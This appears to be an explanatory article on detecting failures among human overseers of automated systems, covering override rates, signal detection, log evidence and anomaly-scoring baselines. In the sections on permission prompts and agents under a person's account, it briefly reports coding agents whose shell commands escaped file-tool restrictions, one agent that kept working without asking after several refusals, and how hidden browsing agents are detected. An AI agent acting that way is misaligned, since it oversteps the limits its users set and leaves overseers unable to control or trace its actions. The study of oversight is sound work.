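# Behavioural baselines for detecting unusual activity by the human overseers of automated systems

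## What it means to monitor the people who oversee automated systems

Human oversight means that a person, the overseer, checks what an automated system decides and can change or stop it. Welfare offices, hospitals, banks and employers use overseers because machines that sort claims, read scans or rank applicants make mistakes. The EU's AI Act also requires oversight for high-risk uses. Overseers can fail too, for example by no longer reading the cases or by acting under pressure, and sometimes someone else is working in the overseer's place. Behavioural monitoring is an attempt to detect these problems from the records of an overseer's work. The behaviour monitor, which consists of software and staff, compares the overseer's activity with a baseline, a statistical description of normal activity for that person, their group or their role. Activity that differs from the baseline by more than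 a set amount is called an anomaly, though it is not necessarily wrong.

A reviewer in a benefits office might receive 200 machine decisions in an eight-hour day, which gives her 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each. She can approve a decision or override it by replacing or rejecting it. If the machine gets 4% of them wrong, there are eight wrong decisions, and nobody tells her which they are. A perfect reviewer would agree with the machine in 96% of cases, while one who approved everything without reading it would agree in 100%. The most visible difference between flawless work and no work is therefore four percentage points, and most real reviewers fall somewhere in between.

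### Approving decisions and watching a running system

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, focuses on the stage at which a person can still step in before the system's output takes effect. The reviewer works at that stage, since no claim goes out until she has approved or overridden it. The safety driver of a self-driving car works at that stage too, but her job is different, because the car acts continuously without asking her and she steps in only when something goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight to cover both deliberate, case-by-case work in medicine and the courts and time-critical supervision of vehicles. In both, the overseer watches for risk and intervenes. An intervention is any act that changes, stops or escalates what the system does.

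The difference matters when judging overseers by their records, because the reviewer makes 200 recorded choices a day while the safety driver may make none for weeks. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators faulted both her distraction and a system design that did too little to guard against it. A log of her interventions up to the crash would probably have resembled that of an attentive driver on an easy road. Gaube and colleagues also count long stretches of passive watching among the tasks that humans are poorly suited to because their vigilance is limited.

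Case-by-case approval also has problems. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 machine-graded exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. This finding reflects participants' impressions from a short workshop, not how many errors they caught, but it suggests that a conscientious person might quickly look for an alternative to reading every case.

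Some overseers are further removed from a system's day-to-day operation. A designer may follow its results over weeks to see whether its accuracy is slipping, and a compliance officer may order changes when it breaks the rules. Gaube and colleagues treat these as separate layers of oversight. Designers and compliance officers make few decisions, and make them irregularly, so a baseline of daily behaviour works far better for the reviewer than for them.

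### How the overseer judges the machine

Each of the reviewer's 200 choices has one of four outcomes. The figures below are invented and describe a day when she works reasonably well.

| | Machine decision is wrong (8) | Machine decision is right (192) |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer overrides | Hit: 6 | Needless override: 4 |
| Overseer approves | Missed intervention: 2 | Correct acceptance: 188 |

The reviewer's hit rate, the share of wrong decisions she overrides, is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Her override rate, the share of all decisions she overrides, is 10 out of 200, or 5%. The organisation sees her override rate every evening, but it cannot see her hit rate because it does not know which decisions were wrong. A colleague who overrode ten cases picked at random would have the same override rate, but would catch about two wrong decisions in a five-day week, compared with the reviewer's thirty.

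Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory, a psychological theory of how people pick out a signal against noise, to the overseer's task. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well she tells wrong decisions from right ones, from response bias, which is how much suspicion she needs before she acts. The override rate mixes the two. The standard measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(needless overrides as a share of right decisions), where z turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. For the day in the table this gives 0.67 + 2.04, or about 2.7. Suppose that after a warning from her manager she becomes more suspicious and catches seven of the eight wrong decisions, but also makes eleven needless overrides. Her override rate rises from 5% to 9% because she objects more readily, but her d′ is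 still about 2.7, so she has become no better at telling wrong decisions from right ones.

Needless overrides do harm by undoing correct decisions, but people who study oversight worry most about automation bias, the habit of relying on the machine's output instead of looking at the evidence. It can make people overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning, or follow a recommendation that is plainly wrong. The second is the reviewer's main risk. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested classifications from an AI tool. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, at every level of experience. At its extreme, the habit becomes rubber-stamping, where people approve decisions without examining them. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this arrangement, in which a person is formally in charge of a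 process that is in effect automatic.

Not all of this is due to laziness. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Reliable automation makes this worse, because it is rational to look elsewhere when the system nearly always works. If the reviewer skims fifty cases, two hours' work at her usual pace, and 4% of cases contain errors, there is roughly a 13% chance (0.96 to the power of 50) that she missed nothing because there was no error to find. Otherwise, some claimant bears the loss, and she probably never hears of it. Parasuraman and Manzey call the result "learned carelessness".

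### Four conditions, and how their loss looks from outside

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions that an overseer must meet to reduce risk: epistemic access (she knows enough about the system and the situation), causal power (she can make a relevant difference), self-control (she can decide on a course of action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (she wants to do the job properly). Each is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. The paper does not cover how the absence of these conditions would appear in a log, so the outward signs described here are partly inference, helped by cases that the EDPS has collected.

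An overseer who lacks knowledge may still work hard, and her ignorance can push her override rate up or down. Sterz and colleagues argue that she need not understand everything, but must know what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what her own intervention would bring about. Without that knowledge, she may spend as much time on each case as before, or even more, but override the system in the wrong cases, or she may stop disagreeing with it. Judges and police officers in the Basque Country have used a tool that scores the risk of severe partner violence. Reportedly, many lacked the training to interpret its scores, and some followed them uncritically.

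Loss of causal power tends to show across whole offices. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisors had formal authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In such an office, the override rate is near zero for everyone, including diligent advisors. Overseers also lack causal power when they intervene and nothing happens. Sterz and colleagues call such ineffective controls "pseudo-options", and a broken stop button is the obvious example. A log would show overrides as usual, and only a comparison with the final outcomes would reveal that they had no effect.

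Sterz and colleagues' examples of lost self-control are severe lack of sleep, intoxication, a seizure, and work so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. As an overseer tires over a shift, her approvals should gradually get faster or more erratic. Coercion is also a loss of self-control, because somebody else controls the overseer's actions, but it may leave far fewer signs. Her speed and override rate could both be ordinary, with only a handful of decisions affected.

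Bad intentions are even harder to detect from totals. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. His override rate might match his colleagues' exactly, so a monitor would have to look at whose cases he overrides. They also mention overseers who change outputs to feel needed, which would produce an excess of overrides.

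Perhaps more often, employers distort overseers' intentions. Under Robodebt, the automated debt-recovery scheme that Australia ran from 2016 to 2019, many employees processed debt notices without proper review, and internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS reports that in experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending followed unfair recommendations as readily as fair ones and tended to put the company's interests first. This makes behavioural monitoring difficult, because when a whole workforce approves without reading, that becomes the baseline and the person who checks looks unusual.

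Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three of the four conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so a reviewer who lacks the knowledge or the power to act is ineffective but not to blame. For monitoring purposes, ineffective oversight counts as an oversight failure only if the overseer is not checking, is not acting freely or in good faith, or is not the person using the account. Missing training and disabled override buttons are faults in the organisation, though they can produce the same monitoring figures as an oversight failure.

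### Inattention, security problems and legitimate change

Suppose the reviewer's overrides drop from ten a day to about five and stay there. One explanation is that she has become inattentive and now reads only half of her cases, approving the rest. Each day she would then make three correct overrides and two needless ones, and let five wrong decisions through.

A second explanation is that the office has installed a new version of the machine that errs in 1% of cases instead of 4%, so it now makes only two wrong decisions a day. With her skill unchanged, she catches one or two of them and still makes about four needless overrides, for a daily total of between five and six overrides. She lets through one wrong decision every other day. The override count is nearly the same as under inattention, but the harm is a tenth as large.

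The remaining possibility is a security problem. Somebody else may be using her account, or she may be approving certain claims because of a threat or a bribe. The number of errors let through is then a poor measure of the damage, because chance no longer determines which decisions are affected. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and outside researchers, treats overseers as part of what an organisation has to secure and counts the four conditions among the assets to protect. It recommends intrusion detection, software that watches computers and networks for signs of a break-in, for the environment in which oversight takes place.

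A count of overrides cannot separate these explanations, but other information can help. If a new version of the machine is the cause, everyone's figures should change on its release date. The roster shows changes of duties, and it may also show a change in case mix (the kinds and difficulty of the cases an overseer receives) if the office has moved her to another type of claim. The explanations still overlap. An overseer who takes on telephone duty has a legitimate reason to work differently, but she also now has the competing tasks under which complacency sets in.

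### How the behaviour monitor judges the overseer

Like the reviewer, the behaviour monitor has a detection problem, but it examines the reviewer's behaviour over a period, such as a week, rather than a single benefit claim.

| | Oversight failure is present | Overseer is working properly |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor raises an alarm | True alarm | False alarm |
| Monitor raises no alarm | Missed failure | Correct silence |

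The two tables are easy to confuse, partly because signal detection theory uses "false alarm" for what the first table lists as a needless override. It is safer to keep that term for the monitor's mistakes about people. The cells of the two tables also don't correspond. The reviewer in the first table let two wrong decisions through that day, but she was working properly, so an alarm about her would have been false. A colleague who approves all 200 decisions without reading them makes 192 correct acceptances, yet he is in a state of oversight failure all day. If his figures resemble those of the rest of the office, his case will also be a missed failure.

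An alarm can be false even when the anomaly behind it is real. When the new version of the machine halves the reviewer's overrides, the monitor correctly detects a departure from her baseline, but she is still doing her job.

The truth is hard to establish at both levels. An organisation may learn later that a particular claim was wrong, for example through an appeal. It has no comparable way to learn that an overseer stopped paying attention one day, unless she admits it or a test reveals it.

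### Where the idea comes from

Two lines of research bear on monitoring overseers, and they start from different ideas of what is normal. One is human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) quotes at length, pointed out that organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. She called this an impossible task. On that view, one should expect an ordinary person in a badly designed job to be inattentive.

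Computer security judged users' activity against their own habits. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a consultancy report on improving a customer's security auditing, started from the premise that a computer's records can be used to establish each user's normal range of session start times, session lengths, and programs and files used. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) gave such profiles a mathematical form. Lunt's *Automated Audit Trail Analysis and Intrusion Detection* (1988) surveyed the first tools and explained that they were needed because no combination of technologies can prevent legitimate users from abusing their authority, which leaves auditing as the last line of defence.

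The 1980 report distinguishes misusers the method should catch from those it might miss. A masquerader, someone who works under another person's name, adds to the real user's activity at odd hours or in odd amounts, and this extra use should be detectable. A legitimate user who misuses his access may show no abnormal pattern, and small misuse would escape any satisfactory statistical method. Detection also depends heavily on how regular the person's habits are, because the hour of use can't look suspicious if someone normally works at any hour of any day.

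Most failing overseers resemble the second, harder case because they are authorised to be logged in. An overseer who has stopped checking leaves no extra trace, since skimmed and careful approvals are both logged simply as approvals. James P. Anderson Co. also warned that audit trails originated in billing and other accounting, were rarely complete, and were almost never suited to the needs of the people responsible for security.

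## What the records of an overseer's work show

Most records of an overseer's work are kept for purposes other than detecting unusual activity, much as early audit trails grew out of billing. The benefits office logs decisions because claimants can appeal, and it records logins for computer security. Almost every trace in these records can have either an innocent or a worrying cause.

### Decisions

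When the reviewer closes a case, the office's software typically stores the case number, her user account, the time and the outcome. This log is useful for judging oversight only if it also keeps the machine's original proposal. Without that, a benefit she corrected from €400 to €520 looks the same in the log as one the machine got right.

An approval is weak evidence that an overseer looked at the case carefully, since the record looks the same if she only skimmed it. An override is somewhat better evidence that she looked at the case. An edit counts as an override if it replaces the machine's decision, as changing the amount of a benefit does, but not if it only corrects a misspelt name. An office that logs both as "edited" will overstate how often she disagrees with the machine.

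Escalations, in which she passes a case to someone else, are ambiguous too. A reviewer can escalate a case because she has noticed something odd or because she wants to be rid of difficult cases. A new instruction to escalate all claims above a certain sum would also suddenly raise everyone's count.

### Queue time and reading time

The time between the machine's proposal and the overseer's approval is the easiest to calculate, since both events are already time-stamped, but it is a poor measure of reading time because it includes the time a case spends in the queue. Suppose the machine releases all 200 proposals at 8:00 and the overseer works through them at 2 minutes and 24 seconds each. The first case takes less than three minutes from proposal to approval and the last takes eight hours, though she spends the same time reading each. The average is about four hours. On another day she has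 meetings all morning, starts at noon and spends 30 seconds on each case. The average rises to about four hours and 50 minutes, even though her reading time has fallen by almost 80%.

Something similar may happen in code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that reviews of AI-written code took longer to arrive even as reviewers commented less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a company where AI came to write about 90% of proposed code changes, times the period from first human review to acceptance separately from the whole cycle. AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others in that period and 22% longer overall. The period excludes the initial wait but includes any time the programmer spends on revisions. Late in the study, the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval. This cut human-review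 times for many changes, but it isn't evidence that anyone was reading faster.

A better record is the time between the overseer opening a case and deciding it. This is only an upper limit on how long she read in that sitting, because she may have done something else, such as answer the phone, while the case was open. Short times are therefore more informative than long ones, since nobody can read a ten-page file in five seconds. But a short time can still be innocent. She may have read a batch of related claims before approving them in quick succession, or recognised a case she had studied the day before.

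### Signs of inspection

Software can log which documents an overseer opens, how far she scrolls and what she writes in the comment field. If she never opened a medical certificate, for example, she probably did not know what it said, unless she had a paper copy or a colleague had told her. If she did open it, the log shows only that it was on her screen.

Comments have turned out to be weak evidence in code review, although they look more promising because a person needs something to say. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) describes a search for lower-effort comments, which would be a sign that reviewers of AI-written code were getting used to approving it. The comments had a median length of 11 words, and 24% had five words or fewer, so the wording had little room to deteriorate. Reviewers also had very individual habits, with some commenting on naming and others on tests or documentation,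 so a single standard for careful comments would misjudge many of them.

Comment rates depend on the denominator. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the number of human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for other changes. The researchers see this as suggestive of reduced attention, but the rate would also fall if changes became longer and received the same number of comments. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports that AI-written changes at one company received about 9% more human comments than others. The median reviewer there continued to leave comments in about three reviews a month while the load per reviewer roughly doubled. These figures could be read as greater engagement with each AI-written change, or as a decline in the share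 of reviews that include any comments.

Gaze is more direct evidence of reading than clicks are. An eye tracker follows the pupils and records which part of the screen a person looks at and for how long. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall. A person can therefore look at something for a long time while working with only ordinary care, or even absent-mindedly. Gaps in the gaze record can also be harmless, since people look away to think and trackers lose their calibration.

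### Account access

The login server can record the account, time, network address and device for each login. These records mainly help show whether the right person is using the account. A login at 3:00 from an unknown laptop in another country is a reason to ask questions, but the reviewer may be travelling with a replacement computer. Swapped shifts, overtime and working from home also make logins look unusual, though less so. A change to the office network can make every employee appear to have moved.

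The records can also look normal when someone other than the reviewer is working. If a colleague sits down at the reviewer's unlocked computer, the hour, place and device are the usual ones. Typing rhythm and mouse movement might reveal the change, since they vary from person to person, but a new mouse or an injured wrist also alters them.

### Bodily measures and a proposed substitute

An electroencephalography (EEG) cap can record an overseer's brain activity, and a strap or watch can record heart rate. These measurements give evidence of mental load, tiredness or stress, but only indirect evidence of whether the overseer is checking the system's work. An overseer's pulse may rise because someone is threatening her, because a case is difficult or because she has just run up the stairs.

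Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite laboratory work that estimated mental load with over 90% accuracy by combining several such measures. They consider the equipment too invasive and fragile for submarine sailors on watch, and say it would raise problems of consent, hygiene and recalibration at every change of watch. In offices, European law also restricts systems that infer workers' emotions.

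Conklin and colleagues instead propose inferring an operator's workload from what the submarine is doing. Their example is a fire control technician, the sailor who runs the combat system and, in their concept, would also monitor a network of nearly a thousand nodes for cyber attacks. Under the proposed rules, the workload counts as high when the boat is at periscope depth, is tracking more than 15 contacts, or has made at least three manoeuvres in the past hour. It counts as low when the boat is deep or the crew is training. As the workload rises, software handles more of the low-value alerts itself and shows the technician only the riskiest. A separate estimate of exposure to attack, based on whether outside communications are active, can lower the software's threshold for interrupting the technician. They leave out the rate at which displays change, partly because an attacker might influence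 it.

This proposal is untested. Its central claim, that readings from the environment predict worse human review, is presented as a hypothesis "rather than a result", and the thresholds still need calibration against real data. The readings would still help a behaviour monitor because they describe the situation independently of the person. If a technician dismisses alerts faster in a crowded strait, the strait may be the reason. However, the estimate covers the whole room, so it cannot show which of two sailors is overloaded. The software would also change the records, because a technician who sees fewer alerts leaves fewer decisions to examine.

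### Predicting correct responses from control-room logs

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports a control-room experiment that tested whether ordinary logs could replace body-worn sensors. It had 92 participants, mostly young chemical engineers, and the analysis used data from 87 of them. Each participant dealt with three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant: a failed pressure control, a failed nitrogen supply, and a cooling fault that threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. One group worked without special support. A second had prioritised alarms, a third also had on-screen procedures, and a fourth had both plus an AI adviser.

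The simulator logged how long people took to switch to manual control (reaction time) and to take corrective action (response time). It also counted the alarms that went off, the alarms people acknowledged and the plant diagrams they opened. For the pressure and nitrogen faults, success meant the pressure was recovering or normal at the end and the plant had not shut down. For the cooling fault, an error meant the reactor set off its highest temperature alarm.

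The best model was a tree-augmented naive Bayes network, which estimates the probability of an error from all the measures and allows each measure to depend on one other. It classified 89.5% of cases correctly across 1,000 random splits of the data into training and test sets. It detected 77.8% of the errors, and 83.8% of its error predictions were right. Logistic regression, a simpler method, classified 86% of cases correctly.

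These figures are less impressive than they look. About 72% of the test cases were successes, so always predicting success would have been right that often. The faults also differed greatly in difficulty. By the network's estimates, averaged over the groups, 99% of people succeeded with the pressure fault, 83% with the nitrogen fault and 35% with the cooling fault. Predicting failure for the cooling fault and success for the others, without considering behaviour, would have been right about 82% of the time, so the rest of the model added perhaps seven percentage points.

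The study's mutual information scores, which measure how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, support the same conclusion. The right-hand column is an interpretation.

| Measure | Mutual information with error | What it mainly describes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alarms | 0.26 | The situation, and partly the operator's earlier actions |
| Type of fault | 0.20 | The situation |
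| Alarms acknowledged | 0.08 | The operator, within the limits of how many alarms occurred |
| Plant diagrams opened | 0.05 | The operator |
| Response time | 0.04 | The operator |
| Type of support | 0.01 | The situation |
| Reaction time | No useful cut-off found | The operator |

Reaction time predicted nothing, although an organisation might expect it to reveal an inattentive operator. In the logistic regression, longer response times went with fewer errors, probably in part because, for the cooling fault, the researchers used "response time" to mean how long a person kept the temperature under control. When they added questionnaire scores for workload and awareness of the situation, the number of alarms and the diagrams opened dropped out of the model.

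The counts also cover whole episodes, so the model classified completed episodes rather than forecasting them. Two groups had their procedures on paper, and the simulator has no record of what they consulted. More importantly for monitoring overseers, the experiment had no condition in which people stopped trying or acted in bad faith. The experiment shows that logs carry some information about whether a willing operator copes with a fault, which is different from detecting an oversight failure.

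### What an approval is worth when software gives it

An approval can be logged without a person having clicked anything. This matters especially for AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and using other software. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 ask the user to approve individual actions as they arise. Some requests include an "always allow" option, and each time the user chooses it, the agent can do more without asking again.

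When a setting approves actions automatically, an approval shows that somebody once chose the setting, not that anyone examined the action or was at the desk. Suppose the benefits reviewer switches on a rule that approves simple claims, and it covers 150 of her 200 daily cases. If errors are as common among those cases as among the rest, six of the day's eight wrong decisions go through unseen. She reads the other 50 cases as well as before and overrides two or three. Her override rate is still about 5% for the cases she reads, but it appears to be little more than 1% in a log that lists all 200 under her name. To interpret that figure, the office needs to know whether a person or a rule approved each case, who set the rule, and whether the reviewer had permission to use it.

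*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when this kind of review fails, using 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that misused their access to a computer's files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the reports. In 31, the approval request did not show the user what the action would do. Six reports involved both problems, so 105 involved at least one. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but permits whatever code the script contains. A user who reads that request carefully learns hardly more than one who ignores it. She lacks what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, so her approval is little evidence of her diligence.

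These counts cannot show how often automatic approval leads to damage, because people have little reason to post about automatic approvals that did no harm. Of the 290 reports, 205 are GitHub issues, mostly problems that users post on the software-sharing site, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of vulnerabilities. Only 158 reports describe confirmed harm, while 49 demonstrate a possible attack and 83 describe a weakness with no demonstrated effect. The researchers worked through 100 reports by hand to define their categories, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its labels.

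A logged refusal can also be weak evidence that the overseer stopped the agent. In 77 of the reports, the restrictions on an agent's built-in file tools did not cover its shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). One developer told Salerno and colleagues that an agent stopped asking after several refusals and carried on with the work. The developer could not tell whether it was still staying within the limits.

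Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, who could give more than one answer, 47.7% said that they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them and 20.6% that they approved them by default. A third said that they had become less careful over time. But most looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) and at unexpected requests (63.6%). Most were also readier to approve requests when the agent worked in an isolated environment (82.2%), and 52.3% checked the result after the agent had finished.

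A quick approval can therefore be a sensible judgement that the action is harmless or that a later check will catch any mistake. It can also result from a deadline, as with an interviewee who had three hours to deliver and was "not going to read anything". An approval log looks the same in all these cases. The survey does not establish how common each one is, because it relies on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, and they may overstate how careful they are. Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of permission requests. They warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may reflect fatigue or habit.

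### AI agents working under a person's account

The reviewer could also give an agent her own login and ask it to clear the queue. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes lending human credentials to agents as a common workaround in organisations whose login systems were built for people. Every later log then shows the agent's actions as hers. The problem grows when one agent passes work to others. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for actions that carry a valid identity at each step but nobody can trace back to a task a human authorised. The agent's supplier may have a detailed record of the session. But according to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), an outside organisation's report gives the supplier no efficient way to find that session among the many it runs.

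Login records help little, because an agent that runs in the reviewer's own browser uses her device and her network. Typing, scrolling and mouse movement are better clues. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with 56 students as they booked flights, shopped and wrote in a forum on a purpose-built website. The researchers trained a classifier on 418 browser features and 50 behavioural features. The browser features were of limited use, particularly when several agents shared a browser set-up, but the behavioural features reliably separated agents from people. Some agents pasted text instead of typing it, jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse, or scrolled in instant leaps. The classifier detected all seven agents, whereas a commercial system from the internet company Cloudflare detected one.

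Other work supports this, with reservations. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) also reports good detection from mouse movement, but its human participants solved CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out bots), while its agents filled in forms and logged in to sites. Removing the features most closely tied to the task lowered the performance score by only about 1%, which is reassuring, but people may still move a mouse differently in a puzzle than in a form. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found that most agents relied on the keyboard, but one, Skyvern, resembled a human in its overall mix of key presses and mouse movements. A more detailed record of events did distinguish Skyvern from a human, and it was also one of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues' classifier detected.

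An office could add similar tracking to its own case software, but overseers may use agents in ways that these experiments do not cover. In the *FP-Agent* experiment, each session came from either an agent or a person, but a reviewer might let an agent read the file and recommend an answer, then click "approve" herself, so the recorded click would be human. Agents that connect directly to the case system, without a browser, leave no mouse movements.

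Undetected agent work can also spoil the baseline. If the agent was already active while the office collected data on normal behaviour, its speed and regularity become part of the reviewer's profile. Suppose it handles half of her 200 cases in 20 seconds each, and she reads the other half at her usual 144 seconds. Her recorded average is then 82 seconds. In a week when she does all the work herself, the average rises to 144 seconds, so her honest work looks anomalous.

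An office may allow a reviewer to have an agent summarise files as long as she makes the decision, so using an agent is not always an oversight failure. If the agent has its own credentials, the log can distinguish its actions from hers. This works only for agents the office knows about. To detect one she runs in secret, the office would have to rely on signs such as typing and mouse movement, and Wang and colleagues caution that future agents may behave more like people.

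## How a baseline of normal behaviour is calculated

A baseline is an estimate, calculated from past records, of what an overseer normally does, such as how many overrides she makes in a day or how long she spends on a case. Before calculating it, an organisation has to decide whose records to use.

### Choosing the comparison

The benefits office can compare the reviewer with her own past, with similar colleagues, or with everyone in the same role. Her own past is a good comparison when habits vary a lot between people. If she has overridden about ten decisions a day for a year, a week of two a day stands out, even if two is normal for a colleague. A personal baseline can also show that someone else is using her account. Javitz and Valdes (1994), in *The NIDES Statistical Component*, describe an intrusion-detection system that the research institute SRI International developed for the US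 Navy. To measure how well it told users apart, they ran one user's ordinary records through another user's profile and counted how many the system flagged. This tests whether the system detects impostors, but not whether it detects legitimate users who have stopped doing their job.

If a reviewer has approved decisions without checking them since her first day, comparing her with her own past won't reveal the problem. Comparing her with colleagues works better. It also helps when working conditions change, because the change affects the colleagues too. *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis* (Weston, Hand and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that finds, for each credit card account, other accounts that have behaved similarly, and flags the account if it later departs strongly from this group. For overseers, the method would flag a reviewer whose overrides fell from ten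 a day to five while her peers stayed at ten, but not if her peers' overrides also fell to five.

If the office chooses peers by their behaviour, it will compare rubber-stampers with other rubber-stampers. It could choose peers by team and type of claim instead, but if a whole team had stopped reading claims, each member would still look normal beside the others. A comparison with everyone in the role, across all offices, could expose such a team. It also provides a baseline for new employees, who have no past record of their own. However, reviewers across a whole country differ so much that this comparison can hide large personal changes. If most reviewers override between 1% and 9% of decisions, someone whose rate drops from 8% to 4% is still within the usual range.

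| Situation | Own past | Peers in the same office | Everyone in the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful reviewer starts to skim | Stands out | Stands out | May look normal |
| A reviewer has skimmed since her first day | Looks normal | Stands out | Probably stands out |
| A whole office stops reading within a month | Everyone stands out | Looks normal | The office stands out |
| A better machine halves overrides in every office | Everyone stands out | Looks normal | Looks normal |

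An office can calculate several baselines at once. Javitz and Valdes's system, for example, kept profiles for individual users, for groups and for the whole computer system. A change in the machine or the rules then shows up as everyone departing from their own past behaviour while the office still resembles the other offices. The table assumes that the office compares people over the same period. Whether that reference period is fixed or moves forward with time is a separate choice.

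### Standard scores and skewed data

The simplest baseline consists of a mean and a standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around the mean. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* used such a profile for measures like the number of logins in a day. It treats a new value as abnormal if it lies more than a chosen number of standard deviations, d, from the mean of past values. The distance is the standard score:

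z = (new value − mean) / standard deviation

If a reviewer's daily overrides have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, a day with 4 overrides has a standard score of −2.

Denning relied on Chebyshev's inequality rather than assuming that the values follow a normal curve. Under this theorem, at most 1/d² of any distribution lies more than d standard deviations from its mean. For d = 4, that limit is 6.25%, while the true share on a normal curve is about one in 16,000. A value four standard deviations from the mean can therefore be mildly unusual or extremely rare, depending on the shape of the data.

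Unusually low counts can also be hard to flag. If the reviewer approves everything in a day, her override count is zero, which is only 3.3 standard deviations below her mean of 10, so a limit of d = 4 could never flag it. Over a five-day week she would normally make 50 overrides, with a standard deviation of about 6.7 if the days vary independently, and zero would be 7.5 standard deviations below the mean. A weekly count therefore makes this behaviour much easier to detect, but she may have approved 1,000 decisions unread by the end of the week.

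Decision times are harder to handle because they are skewed, with most fairly short and a few very long. Suppose ten of the reviewer's cases take 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 110, 140, 200 and 600 seconds. The mean is 144 seconds, her usual pace, although eight of the ten cases took less. The standard deviation is 167 seconds, mostly because of the longest case. An approval after five seconds is only 0.8 standard deviations below the mean, and even an impossible time of zero seconds would be only 0.9 below, so no approval can score as suspiciously fast on this scale.

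Taking logarithms solves the problem by turning ratios into distances, so that 50 seconds is as far from 100 as 100 is from 200. The mean of the logarithms corresponds to about 101 seconds, and the five-second approval is now 3.8 standard deviations below it. The median, or middle value, is useful because a single extreme time has little effect on it. If the reviewer leaves the longest case open over lunch, so that 600 seconds become 6,000, the mean of the original times rises from 144 to 684 seconds while the median stays at 85.

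Javitz and Valdes avoided assumptions about the shape of the data by scoring how rare a value had been in the past. For each measure, their system recorded how often past values had fallen into each of 32 intervals. In a simplified example, they count the audit records a user has generated in the last few minutes. The count was below 10 in 1% of cases, 10 to 20 in 7%, 20 to 40 in 35%, 40 to 80 in 18%, 80 to 160 in 28%, and 160 to 320 in 11%. To score a new count of 60, the system adds the 18% for its interval to the shares of all the rarer intervals (11%, 7% and 1%) and gets 37%. The score is the number of standard deviations from the mean that a normal variable exceeds, in either direction, 37% of the time, which is about 0.9. A count below 10 scores about 2.6, and a count in the most common interval scores 0.

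This method suits skewed data but needs many observations. If the office has only 20 past days of data for a reviewer, each day accounts for 5% of her distribution, and the system cannot distinguish a one-in-20 day from a one-in-1,000 day.

An overseer's record contains many measures, and the office may want to combine them into one score. Javitz and Valdes did this by squaring each measure's score and averaging the squares. This can dilute a strong signal. If one measure out of ten scores 3 and the others score 0.5, the result is 1.1, about the same as on an unremarkable day when all ten score slightly over 1. The average also leaves out the relationships between measures, which Javitz and Valdes acknowledged as a loss of useful information. A day of very short decision times might be normal for the reviewer, and so might a day of many overrides, but she may never have had both on the same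 day.

### When there are only a few decisions

Suppose the team as a whole overrides 4% of decisions, which is also the machine's error rate. A reviewer who makes no overrides in 50 decisions has an observed rate of 0%, but a reviewer whose long-run rate is exactly 4% would have the same result 13% of the time (0.96 to the power of 50). In a team of ten careful reviewers who each handle four blocks of 50 decisions a day, about five of the 40 blocks would contain no overrides.

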